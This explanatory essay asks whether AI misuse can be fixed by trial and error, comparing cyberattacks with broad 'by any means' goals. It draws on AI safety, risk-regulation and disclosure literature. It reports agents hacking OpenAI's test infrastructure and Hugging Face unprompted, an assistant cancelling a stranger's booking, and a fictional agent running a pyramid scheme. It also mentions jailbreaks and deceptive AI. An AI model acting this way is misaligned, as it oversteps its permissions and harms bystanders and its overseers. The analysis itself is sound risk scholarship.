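# Can misuse of AI be corrected step by step? Cyberattacks compared with broad goals pursued by any means

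## Two kinds of misuse and the claim that only one can be corrected step by step

A person misuses artificial intelligence (AI) by deliberately directing an AI system to do something harmful, such as defrauding strangers or attacking a computer network. Societies deal with many harms from technology through trial-and-error correction, in which they let a system run, observe the harm it does, and change it to make that harm rarer or smaller. Computer security depends heavily on this process. Software contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. After someone finds a flaw or is harmed by it, the software's makers issue a patch, a change that removes the flaw.

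Some researchers doubt that the same method can work when a person gives an AI agent a goal and lets it choose the means. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can, with little or no human oversight, make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it works through multi-step tasks, and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. In Joshua Krook's example in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a chatbot recommends a train from Paris to London, while an agent also books the ticket.

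"Break into this company's mail server" is a bounded task, which specifies the act the person wants and ends when the agent has done it. "Make me as rich as possible, by any means" is a broad goal. It specifies only an outcome and leaves the methods, the scale and the stopping point to the agent, which might trade shares, found a company, run a fraud or break into mail servers. The two kinds of misuse can overlap, because a broad goal is a form of instruction rather than a field of crime, and a cyberattack may be one of the steps towards it. The mail server task also leaves the agent some choice, since it can get in through a software flaw or with a stolen password. But the person has fixed the target and the end, so a defender who knows them has something definite to guard.

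### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Writers on this subject often describe the danger of broad goals as unbounded, and the word can mean at least three things.

From here on, "unbounded risk" means risk whose possible loss has no limit short of total or permanent ruin, a loss after which no further correction is possible. Human extinction is the clearest case. Another is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

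"Unbounded" can also refer to the methods. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish deontological objectives, which score an agent's actions, from consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome. In their model an agent chooses a policy π, a complete plan of behaviour. The policy leads to each outcome o with probability ρ(o | π), and the objective gives each outcome a score r(o). A very capable agent picks the policy that maximises the expected score, Σ ρ(o | π) r(o). Actions affect this sum only through the outcomes they bring about. If the score measures only the user's bank balance, a fraud and an honest business that earn the same amount get the same score. The same freedom of method makes such objectives attractive, because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it.

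The third meaning concerns whether a goal has a stopping point. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, reserves the word "task" for a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded space, a limited time and a limited amount of effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task in this sense, because more effort always yields more paperclips. A goal can also fail to be a task in a less obvious way. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick's objective U equals 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. This goal is limited in space and time, and its maximum score is 1. Yet the broomstick can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, since its cameras or memory might be faulty.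 Adding another bucket slightly raises the probability that it is full, and so raises the expected value of U. Because more effort can always raise the expected value a little further, an agent that maximises it keeps pouring for as long as it can.

The remedy in the Arbital entry is to treat any policy with an expected value of at least 0.95 as good enough, so that the broomstick can carry out one such policy and stop. This threshold still doesn't limit the damage, because flooding the whole workshop also fills the cauldron and passes the threshold.

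An instruction can lack one of these limits and keep the others, as the middle rows below show.

| Instruction | Limit on the loss | Method | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into this company's mail server | Usually, what the company and its contacts have at stake | Largely fixed | When the agent is in |
| Release this pandemic virus | None | Fixed | When the virus is out |
| Get me into Thursday's gym class | Small | Open | When the place is booked |
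| Fill the cauldron, as surely as you can | A flooded workshop | Fixed: pour water | None |
| Make me as rich as possible, by any means | None in the wording | Open | None |

The last instruction lacks all three, but the first column works differently from the others. Wording alone can leave the method open or omit a stopping point, but it can't make a loss unlimited, because that depends on what the agent can do. A weak agent told to make its user rich by any means will probably just lose the user some money. The wording does, however, remove the reasons to hold back. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) contrast open-ended goals such as "maximize pleasure", which have no restriction in time or space, with closed-ended ones such as "have fun tonight". They argue that an extreme amount of power or resources serves many open-ended goals better than a moderate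 amount. Money and computing power are instrumental subgoals, meaning they are useful for almost any goal, but a closed-ended goal such as having fun tonight requires only a limited amount of them.

### Bengio's argument of May 2023

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published in May 2023, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio uses a chain of hypotheses and claims to argue that one person's instruction might end in catastrophe. He reasons that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence in a machine is possible. A computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because it could copy itself onto many other computers, pool what the copies learned and read the whole internet fairly quickly. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. Bengio concludes that somebody could build a superintelligent agent that pursues goals on its own. Such an agent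 would be "potentially rogue", meaning that it could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, unless its goals guaranteed that it would not.

The risk of misuse depends on who can set an AI's goals. Bengio expected that people would give agents goals in ordinary language, as they already did with chatbots, so almost anyone could dictate a harmful one, "even if that goal is imperfectly understood by the AI". Some people do want mass harm, out of hatred, a sense of injustice or a psychotic episode. What they do has been limited because they are few and, as individuals, generally lack the means. A publicly available recipe for a capable agent would give them the means, even though their number stayed the same. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a hundred million had the motive. A world of eight billion would then contain eighty such people, and in Bengio's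 account one or a few are enough.

He contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which also give people the power of mass killing. A nuclear bomb requires huge capital and expertise, and a single bomb does disastrous but local damage. An agent told to find ways to destroy humanity would not need a state's resources, and once the code and hardware were cheap, the person giving the order would not need much skill. The damage would also not be naturally confined to one area.

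Bengio also did not think that the safeguards of the time would hold. Within months of ChatGPT's release, users had found "jailbreaks", prompts that got around its restrictions. People could also avoid a company's safeguards altogether by writing their own standing instructions for an open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and alter the files of such a model, and nobody can recall them. Bengio imagined uses ranging from small attempts at getting rich to genocidal instructions. He wrote that the genocidal kind would require a sufficiently powerful and intelligent AI, "which is fortunately not yet the case". Somebody had already told an AI agent to destroy humanity, in an experiment known as ChaosGPT, but the attempt failed.

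Bengio's remark about capability described the AI of 2023. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that by August 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents, without being asked, spent weeks exploiting the company's own testing infrastructure and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Michael Dalton, a researcher at OpenAI, expected that attackers would soon deploy such groups of agents on purpose. These agents were far from able to destroy humanity, but the incident weakens any reply to Bengio that relies on how clumsy agents were in 2023.

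The argument establishes less than it may seem to. Bengio conceded that an agent able to cause a catastrophe might not cause one, but answered that a careful society would not take the chance. He also moved quickly from the claim that an agent is smarter than any person to the claim that it would succeed against everyone trying to stop it, including people with capable AI systems of their own. The essay is mainly a case for acting beforehand, and it leaves mostly open whether people could instead learn from smaller failures along the way.

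### When a harmless goal leads to crime

Bengio argued that disaster could come from well-meaning users as well as genocidal ones. An AI asked to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of the human population, because people are the main obstacle and the instructions did not make clear what counts as harm.

This second danger is usually called misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes the two by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, who intentionally instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, while in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm the developer did not intend. To prevent misuse, a developer tries to keep bad actors from getting access to dangerous capabilities. To guard against misalignment, it trains the system to behave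 as intended and also monitors it as a company might monitor an employee it does not trust. The paper adds that many real cases will mix the two.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that reducing misalignment can make catastrophic misuse easier, because an AI has to follow its operator fairly reliably before the operator can use it to, say, set up a dictatorship. How much obedience a misuser needs probably depends on the goal. Causing destruction through an agent takes much less control than ruling a country through one, which is why Bengio could allow that the agent might understand its goal imperfectly.

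One of Krook's scenarios combines the two dangers. A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It writes the plan and the accounts, then hires people through an online labour platform to register a company and organise meetings. Within weeks the scheme is running, and the agent has invented a fringe cult to inspire its followers. The user, who never intended a crime, returns and is shocked. On a traditional legal analysis, mainly of English law, Krook finds that perhaps nobody is liable. The agent is not a legal person, the developer did not foresee the scheme, the user had no criminal intent, and the hired helpers are guilty only if they knew what they were part of. Across five scenarios with four parties in each, the only party Krook considers clearly liable is a user who asks an agent to help rob a bank.

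The instruction "Make me as rich as possible, by any means" falls somewhere between the two. The user has not asked for a crime but has waived any objection to one. Whether this is an accident or recklessness depends largely on what the user could foresee. Krook expects users to find it harder to claim surprise as it becomes common knowledge that agents break the law in pursuit of their goals, so an instruction that leads to an accident now could be considered reckless in a few years.

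A small case of this kind has already occurred. Axios reported that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a fitness class, and the assistant found a flaw that let it reserve places months further ahead than the gym allowed. When the man later wanted a better position on a waitlist, the assistant discovered that the system let customers cancel one another's places, and it removed a stranger from the list. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber agency, noted that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not undo it. The man was hardly a misuser, but someone who did not care about strangers could have typed the same request and got the same result. A filter that refuses harmful requests would have let both through. For broad goals, then, containment depends largely on monitoring what the agent does, whatever its user intended.

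### The claim in four premises

The claim that only the first kind of misuse yields to step-by-step correction rests on four premises:

1. Cyber harms are visible, survivable and repairable.
2. Blocking methods does not stop a broad goal.
3. A misused agent could cause ruin.
4. Early failures will not teach enough in time.

Premise 1 supports the claim that cyberattacks can be corrected step by step. If it is false, patching may be inadequate for both kinds of misuse, and the distinction between them weakens. The other three premises support the claim that broad goals pursued by any means cannot be corrected this way, and all three must be true. If blocking fails but the agent can never do worse than fraud, the result is a persistent crime problem of the kind societies survive and learn from. If ruin is possible but smaller disasters reliably come first and show how to prevent it, correction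 still works, though those disasters do harm.

The first premise reflects a common but disputed view. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says that cyber risks "are not typically regarded as catastrophic", but it also cites an argument that cyberwarfare is an underrated source of catastrophe. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further and warns of failures that spread across infrastructure faster than people can respond. The attackers it describes don't need state backing, because attempts are cheap and an agent can make so many that even a low success rate is profitable.

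The main support for premise 2 is the number of possible routes. Marklund and colleagues write that a designer can typically patch an objective to rule out any one failure after identifying it, but that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. Their proof that a sufficiently capable agent then tends towards catastrophe concerns a well-intentioned designer with an imperfect objective, so it does not apply directly to misuse. It also relies on strong simplifications, including that the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of another. They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something useful. Liming Zhu, in CSIRO's *AI Alignment*, agrees that nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find, but observes that a bad step, such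 as "Cancel somebody else's booking", is much easier to recognise once it appears in a plan. Premise 2 would also fail if every harmful route depended on the same resource or step, because defenders could then guard that bottleneck.

Experts disagree most openly about premise 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a loss of control: AI systems need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Expert opinion on the likelihood of a loss of control varies greatly. Misuse affects the second condition, because a malicious user can try to supply the propensity through instructions. It remains uncertain whether the model will follow them and whether it has the capabilities and the opportunity.

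Premise 4 depends on warning incidents, harmful but survivable events that show a danger before a worse form of it arrives. Shah and colleagues hold that developers cannot wait for severe harms to happen in the real world before deciding how to prevent them. Yet their approach assumes that AI capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research, which would let developers test their safeguards repeatedly and find mistaken assumptions as the systems improve. They do not assume that this growth will take a long time. If AI speeds up AI research, the warnings might arrive in the right order and still leave very little time to act.

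## What trial and error needs in order to work

People learn from a harm in five steps. The harm occurs, people notice it, they trace it to a cause, they repair the cause, and the repair holds. Software patching follows these steps, and so does much of the regulation of drugs, cars and pesticides. Each step works only under certain conditions, and if one fails, the same harm can return at full strength.

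### The correction loop

Trial and error works only if people can still respond after the harm. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, points out that some environmental policies amount to trials on the whole planet. Some errors are also irreversible, such as the extinction of a species, or can take centuries to undo, such as the contamination of an aquifer.

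Trial and error also works poorly when harms are too rare to learn from. *Your Book Review*, an essay on a history of nuclear regulation, describes how commercial nuclear power ran for its first fifteen years without a major accident. Because the plants hardly ever malfunctioned, the industry had little data for anticipating the next failure. Trial and error is therefore best suited to harms that are small and fairly frequent.

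Somebody then has to notice the harm soon enough to act. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, according to Morone and Woodhouse, and the evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. Damage grows during such a delay. The number of possible hazards can also overwhelm the people watching for them. More than sixty thousand chemicals were in commercial use in the United States when their book appeared, and regulators lacked the information to decide which to examine first.

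A harm is harder to trace to its cause when it is spread thinly over many people or has many possible causes. In the early and mid-1970s, for example, the popular media mainly suspected industrial chemicals of causing cancer, but most cancer researchers ranked tobacco, a high-fat diet, alcohol and radiation higher. Careful estimates attributed 4 to 10 percent of cancer deaths to air and water pollution and chemicals used at work and by consumers, combined. A government that had acted only on the popular suspicion would have left most of the causes in place.

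A repair requires somebody with the means, authority and time to make it. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) describes a trap in which a new industry gains enough political power to block a rule before an agency can show enough harm to justify it. The article proposes letting agencies impose a temporary ban while they organise experiments on the technology, so that they have evidence before the industry is entrenched.

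Finally, the repair has to last without creating a new danger. Nichols and Wildavsky warn in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that a safety device added to a nuclear plant interacts with the rest of the plant, sometimes in ways that threaten safe operation. Misuse, unlike an ordinary accident, also involves an opponent who can study the repair and adapt to it, as a burglar can study a new lock.

The total damage from one type of attack depends on how good the repairs are. Suppose the first attack does 100 units of damage, and each repair halves the damage from the next attack of that type. The damage runs 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 200, however long the attacks continue. In general, if each repair leaves a fraction r of the previous damage, the total approaches 100/(1 − r). If each repair removes only a tenth of the damage, r is 0.9 and the total approaches 1,000,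 which is still finite but five times as large.

It isn't enough for each attack to do less damage than the one before. Suppose the first attack does 100 units of damage, the second 100/2, the third 100/3 and the thousandth 100/1,000. The total reaches about 293 after ten attacks and 749 after a thousand, and eventually passes any limit, because each repair reduces the damage per attack by a smaller share than the previous repair did.

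New types of attack also keep appearing. If one new type appears every year and each existing type strikes once a year, annual losses level off at 200 when each repair halves the loss from the next attack of that type, and at 1,000 when it removes a tenth. Trial and error can therefore limit the losses without ending them. All these calculations assume that the victims can withstand the first loss of 100 and are still there to make the repair.

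### Wildavsky's case for learning from error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought modern societies had become too afraid of error. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that learning from error usually makes people safer than trying to predict and prevent harm. He called the first strategy resilience and the second anticipation. *Anticipation Versus Resilience* gives examples from medicine. Banning the sale of certain drugs is anticipation, because it tries to prevent harm before any occurs. A drug industry that can respond to a new disease with a new drug provides resilience.

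Part of Wildavsky's case concerns the limits of prediction. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter about the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he observed that possible evils are endless compared with those that have occurred (Wildavsky, 1979). A society that tries to guard against all of them uses up the resources it would need to respond to a surprise. It also tends to concentrate its response in a few large organisations, which may all be wrong at once when the surprise comes.

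He also argued that forbidding error reduces safety. He opposed a policy he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. Early models of a technology are rarely reliable, and people remove the faults as they gain experience. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from, and more faults remain. He wrote that the steam engine would never have met this requirement. The lost benefits are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people an uninvented drug would have saved.

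*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, sets out the principles behind this view. One is that the same acts and objects produce both safety and harm, so a policy should be judged by its net benefit rather than by whether it does any harm. Another is that a system can remain stable only if its parts take risks. In a competitive market, for instance, individual firms can fail while the market as a whole adapts.

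Wildavsky did not apply this reasoning to every danger. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and in the 1979 letter he proposed guarding in advance against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils. A year earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. The principle about parts and wholes has a similar limit, because backups and competitors protect the whole only if one part can fail without bringing down the others.

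But he preferred anticipation only when people know what to prevent, when, how and how much, and then act on that knowledge. These strict conditions are hard to meet when trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, since the usual worry about a capable agent is that nobody knows which method it will choose. Katzman (1988), in *Book Reviews*, suggested prevention for familiar technologies whose consequences are not catastrophic, and a general capacity to recover for unfamiliar ones. Neither suggestion fits an AI agent capable of causing ruin, which would be both unfamiliar and catastrophic.

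The historical evidence partly supports Wildavsky. Morone and Woodhouse expected to find that the United States had regulated risky technologies badly, but found a surprisingly good record. In the country's worst reactor accident, at Three Mile Island, residents within fifty miles received an average radiation dose of less than 1 percent of their yearly background exposure. Thousands of experiments that spliced genetic material between organisms had caused no known health problems. But regulators had also taken precautions. In varying degrees, they had limited the possible damage, assumed the worst where they were uncertain, tested for hazards and set priorities among them. The record therefore supports combining learning with precaution more than relying on learning alone.

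Short makes a related criticism of Wildavsky's inference that, because safety has generally improved, the benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers. He replies that many supposedly new hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, and that the monitoring that led to these discoveries might not have happened without active governments. He adds that Wildavsky compares total benefits with total harms and gives little weight to who is harmed. People hurt by somebody else's experiment may take little comfort in a benefit to society as a whole.

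### Bostrom and the error that nobody survives

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom began from the kind of harm that Wildavsky treated as an exception. He classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global, and either endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or cope with it, while a terminal harm destroys its victims or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal. They would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

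Bostrom argued that trial and error shaped people's attitudes to risk through disasters such as car accidents, Chernobyl, epidemics and the two world wars. These were terrible for their victims, but humanity survived each one and could change its behaviour afterwards. With existential risks, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would need the foresight to identify new threats and the willingness to pay for prevention before any such disaster occurred.

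This conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, since nobody can learn from an error that ends all learning. But it doesn't settle which hazards are of this kind. Bostrom includes any hazard that people can't rule out given what they know. His earliest man-made example is the first atomic explosion, because some people at the time feared it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible. Wildavsky would object that people can imagine such dangers without end, and that every precaution has drawbacks.

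The two positions therefore overlap, since Wildavsky accepted anticipation for errors beyond recovery and Bostrom accepted trial and error for ordinary disasters. They disagree about how much people can learn from small errors about an unrecoverable one. Bostrom allowed in a footnote that milder events are sometimes informative. For example, small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the probability of one that would destroy humanity. He added that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

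Learning from small errors can greatly reduce the long-run chance of ruin. Suppose the chance of ruin is 0.5 percent every year. The chance of surviving 50 years is then 0.995 to the 50th power, or about 78 percent, so the chance of ruin is about 22 percent. If people instead learn from near misses and cut the yearly chance by a tenth each year, from 0.5 to 0.45 to 0.405 percent and so on, the total chance of ruin stays below 5 percent, however long they continue.

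| Yearly chance of ruin | Total after 10 years | After 50 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 63% |
| Falls by a tenth each year from the start | 3.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Stays at 0.5% for 20 years, then falls by a tenth each year | 4.9% | 13% | 14% |

The first two rows are still fairly similar after ten years, but they diverge later because a constant small chance of ruin keeps adding up. The last row shows how much learning late raises the risk. Learning also has to outpace any growth in the danger. If more capable AI instead raised the yearly chance by a tenth each year, ruin within 50 years would be almost certain.

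People can learn little about their yearly risk of ruin from a long record without it. If the yearly chance of ruin is 0.5 percent, they have a 78 percent chance of going 50 years without it. If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, they have a 95 percent chance. Fifty years without ruin is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely at the lower risk, even though that risk is five times smaller. People would have to get most of their information from near misses, and they can learn from a near miss only if they recognise it as one.

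### When people do not know what to look for

John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want), is mainly concerned with whether people can recognize problems. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) describes the usual method of engineering as trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and repeating until the design works. He reasons that if this method works for alignment, humanity probably survives, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails. Two widely discussed causes of failure are a sudden jump in AI capabilities and an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its makers. Wentworth focuses on causes that require neither.

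Trial and error can fail when people hide a problem while appearing to fix it. For example, a software executive might pay developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. If the developers stop the software from reporting errors, it fails silently and customers are no better off. Wentworth sees the same danger in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI to behave in ways that people rate highly. This fixes some problems, but it also favours behaviour whose faults the raters overlook.

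People can also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The design works, he shares it online, and the world gets clean power. But the generator is easy to turn into a bomb. He could have learned this by asking the model, but he didn't ask. No test of the generator as a power source would have revealed the danger. The example bears directly on misuse because an innocent user obtains a design that malicious people can later use.

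Asking an AI which questions to ask may not solve the problem, because a correct warning is of limited use to somebody who can't tell it from a false one. For example, a medieval lord might be at war with somebody who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord sees his enemy run water through dung and mix the product with coal and brimstone, which looks no more dangerous than a shaman's ceremony. One adviser warns that the powder will explode. Another claims that the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which adviser is right, and to check the first claim he would have to follow instructions he doesn't understand and mix explosives at home.

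Leaded gasoline shows how trial and error can fail when harm is delayed. It made engines run more smoothly, and a short laboratory test could not have revealed the harm it did to people over decades of wide use. Wentworth notes that lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and he suggests that a worse harm of this sort could weaken humanity before a more obvious cause drove it extinct. He does not think that particular scenario is very likely, but it shows that a gradual path to extinction is possible.

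His last problem concerns measurement. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether he should. A persuader can try many messages and count which ones work, but no similar count shows whether Bob has chosen well. Similarly, police can reduce reported crime without preventing crime, for example by suppressing complaints. If institutions and AI systems keep getting better at scoring well on such measures, the measures drift away from what people wanted, and there may be no point at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

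Readers of the essay raised several objections in its comments:

- **Competition removes bad organisations.** A company that hides its problems loses customers, and a government that does so loses elections, usually long before the damage threatens everyone. Another reader doubted that this would protect people from a single AI with one set of goals, because the protection comes from the many people with different goals who leave a failing organisation and join another.
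- **The loop can work partially.** One critic accused Wentworth of a false choice between a loop that works and one that fails. Human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, and research might improve the balance enough to matter. Wentworth answered that companies already fix the faults their customers notice, and that cases in which a little more of the same would tip the outcome are rare.
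- **Irreversibility is the deeper problem.** Repeated attempts may find a solution eventually, but not necessarily within the number of attempts available. Wentworth agreed. The same reader added that the problem itself changes as AI systems become more capable, so people are not even practising on the same task.
- **The makers of leaded gasoline knew.** According to one reader, its inventors were aware of the harm and continued for profit. If so, the loop broke less at noticing the harm than at repairing it.

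*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, discusses a scenario in which a very cautious team works with an AI of roughly human ability that mostly accepts correction. It gives three kinds of danger, capability jumps, deception and confusion about the goal, rough chances of 25, 50 and 70 percent respectively of causing doom. The chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. This is a guess by somebody who would still consider the project reckless, but it differs from Wentworth's near certainty of failure. Wentworth answered that people who observe a convenient sign of what they care about are usually not measuring what they think they are. He accepted that fields can make progress where enough customers can recognise problems themselves.

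That exception helps with many forms of misuse. A person who loses their savings to fraud usually finds out and has good reason to complain, whereas no one is in a similar position to report an AI's inner motives. The exception helps less when the harm is slow or its victims can't identify the source. A capable agent pursuing a broad goal might favour such harms because they provoke less resistance.

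### Why the average of past losses can mislead

Even people who notice and record every incident can underestimate a danger. Some losses can be far larger than the average, unlike adult heights, where even the largest are fairly close to it. In a Pareto distribution, every loss L is at least m, and the probability that it exceeds any larger amount x is P(L > x) = (m/x)^α. A lower tail exponent α makes huge losses more common. The expected loss is αm/(α − 1) when α is above 1 and infinite when α is 1 or less.

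If the smallest possible loss is 1 and the exponent is 1.1, the expected loss is 11, but half of all incidents cause losses below 1.9. The worst 1 percent of incidents, those with losses above about 66, account for roughly two thirds of the expected loss. A record of 50 incidents has a 61 percent chance of containing none of these, and its average will then be about 3.8, around a third of the true value. Occasionally a record includes an enormous loss and its average is far too high, but most records make the risk look smaller than it is.

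When the exponent is exactly 1, losses between 1 and 10 contribute as much to the expected loss as losses between 10 and 100, or in any higher tenfold range. The true expected loss is finite because real losses have an upper limit, at most the loss of everything. But most of it may come from disasters larger than any yet seen. The exponent is an assumption, not a measurement of AI incidents, though such heavy tails are common in systems whose parts feed back on one another, such as power grids and financial markets.

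### How small harms can add up to a catastrophe

Feedback of this kind is central to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Most writing on AI and human extinction imagines one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh proposes a second, accumulative path, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems a society depends on, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

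In her account, a disturbance begins in one place, spreads through connected systems, grows as failures reinforce one another, and finally pushes the whole system past a threshold. For example, an error in one AI's output might enter other systems that rely on that output and grow with each use. The society may partly recover along the way and still become more fragile overall.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Surveillance has weakened trust in government, and insecure household devices give criminals a way into networks. None of this ends civilisation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots follow, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order.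 Governments dealing with crises at home cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

She considers the objection that earlier civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its prospects for good. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That example supports her claim about speed better than her claim about permanence, since the pandemic disrupted economies and supply chains but civilisation did not collapse. She also considers the objection that such a process is too complex to predict, and answers that the complexity is real and that societies should monitor it. Her scenario is a thought experiment that shows how such a collapse could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

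The earlier calculation of repair costs was based on the assumption that every attack is a separate loss. Suppose instead that a society starts with 100 units of resilience, each incident destroys one unit, and each repair restores nine tenths of a unit. Every repair looks like a success, but after 500 incidents half of the resilience is gone, and a shock that the society could have survived at the start may now be fatal.

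The final shock in Kasirzadeh's scenario is a cyberattack on power grids, a bounded task that people usually expect to correct step by step. Harm that arrives in increments therefore may not stay contained. She recommends central control of the most advanced AI development to guard against a decisive catastrophe. She recommends a different approach for an accumulative one: a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that no single bank would notice.

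## How cyberattacks are contained by finding and fixing flaws

Most cyberattacks do far less harm than the one in Kasirzadeh's scenario, partly because people continually find and fix the flaws that attackers use, following agreed steps and deadlines.

### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that lets an outsider take control of any computer running a popular program. Announcing it immediately would alert attackers before users could protect themselves. Researchers therefore usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means they report the flaw privately to the program's maintainers and agree not to publish it before a deadline. The deadline gives the maintainers time to fix the flaw and a reason not to delay.

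Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, uses AI to find flaws in other people's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens most deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027.

| Step | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Contact an outside coordinator if the maintainers don't reply | 30 days after the report | 15 days |
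| Publish a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days after the report | 30 days |
| Publish any other flaw | 90 days after the report | 45 days |
| Publish a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Share full technical details | 45 days after the patch | 30 days after the patch |

If Anthropic reports a critical flaw on 1 February 2027, it will send the maintainers guidance and, where possible, a proposed patch. If they haven't replied by 16 February, it will try to bring in an outside coordinator. If they release a patch on 21 February, the flaw receives a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and users learn that they need to update. Anthropic waits until 23 March to share the full technical details. Anthropic will publish the flaw if there is no patch by 3 March, unless the two sides have agreed on more time. It allows extra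 time when the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or when the repair requires a change to a shared technical standard.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the shorter deadlines. AI can help write patches, and when one model can find a flaw, another model is increasingly likely to find it too. If somebody else has a 0.2 percent chance each day of finding the same flaw, the chance that nobody does within 90 days is about 84 percent. If AI raises the daily chance to 2 percent, the chance that nobody finds it is 16 percent over 90 days and 55 percent over 30. A shorter deadline therefore helps if the maintainers can meet it. If they can't, publication tells attackers about the flaw while every user is still exposed.

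The last step is for users to install the patch. Companies often test an update first to make sure it doesn't break their other software. In the meantime, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out where the flaw was. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers exploit it before the software's maker knows about it, and an n-day once it is public and has a patch. Attackers can use an n-day only against computers whose owners haven't installed the patch.

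Some users stop receiving patches because the software's maker no longer supports their version. Microsoft planned to stop updating Windows 10 in October 2025 but has extended the updates twice, now to October 2027 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*).

### Why one patch works against every attacker

A patch changes a program so that the input that used to give an attacker control no longer does. It works equally well against a thief looking for bank details, a spy looking for documents and an AI agent told to make its user rich, so the maintainers don't need to know who the attackers are or what they want. One patch can also protect millions of computers, whereas arresting an attacker leaves the flaw for others to use.

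Each patch removes only one flaw, and an attacker who knows of another can use it instead. If the task is to break into one company's mail server, though, every patch removes one of a limited number of ways in. An agent with a broad goal, such as making money, can ignore the server and look for money elsewhere. Patching protects software against both kinds of misuse, but it can contain only harms that depend on software flaws.

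### How AI companies correct misuse

AI companies have a similar process for misuse of their own models. They monitor use for signs of misuse, ban the accounts responsible and publish some of what they find. They also use these cases to improve their safeguards, for example by training a model to refuse similar requests.

Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* (2025) describes two cases that Anthropic disclosed in August of that year. Hackers used Claude to steal personal data on a large scale and extort the victims, and North Koreans used it to get remote jobs at American companies. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the extortion and built an automated filter to detect similar activity.

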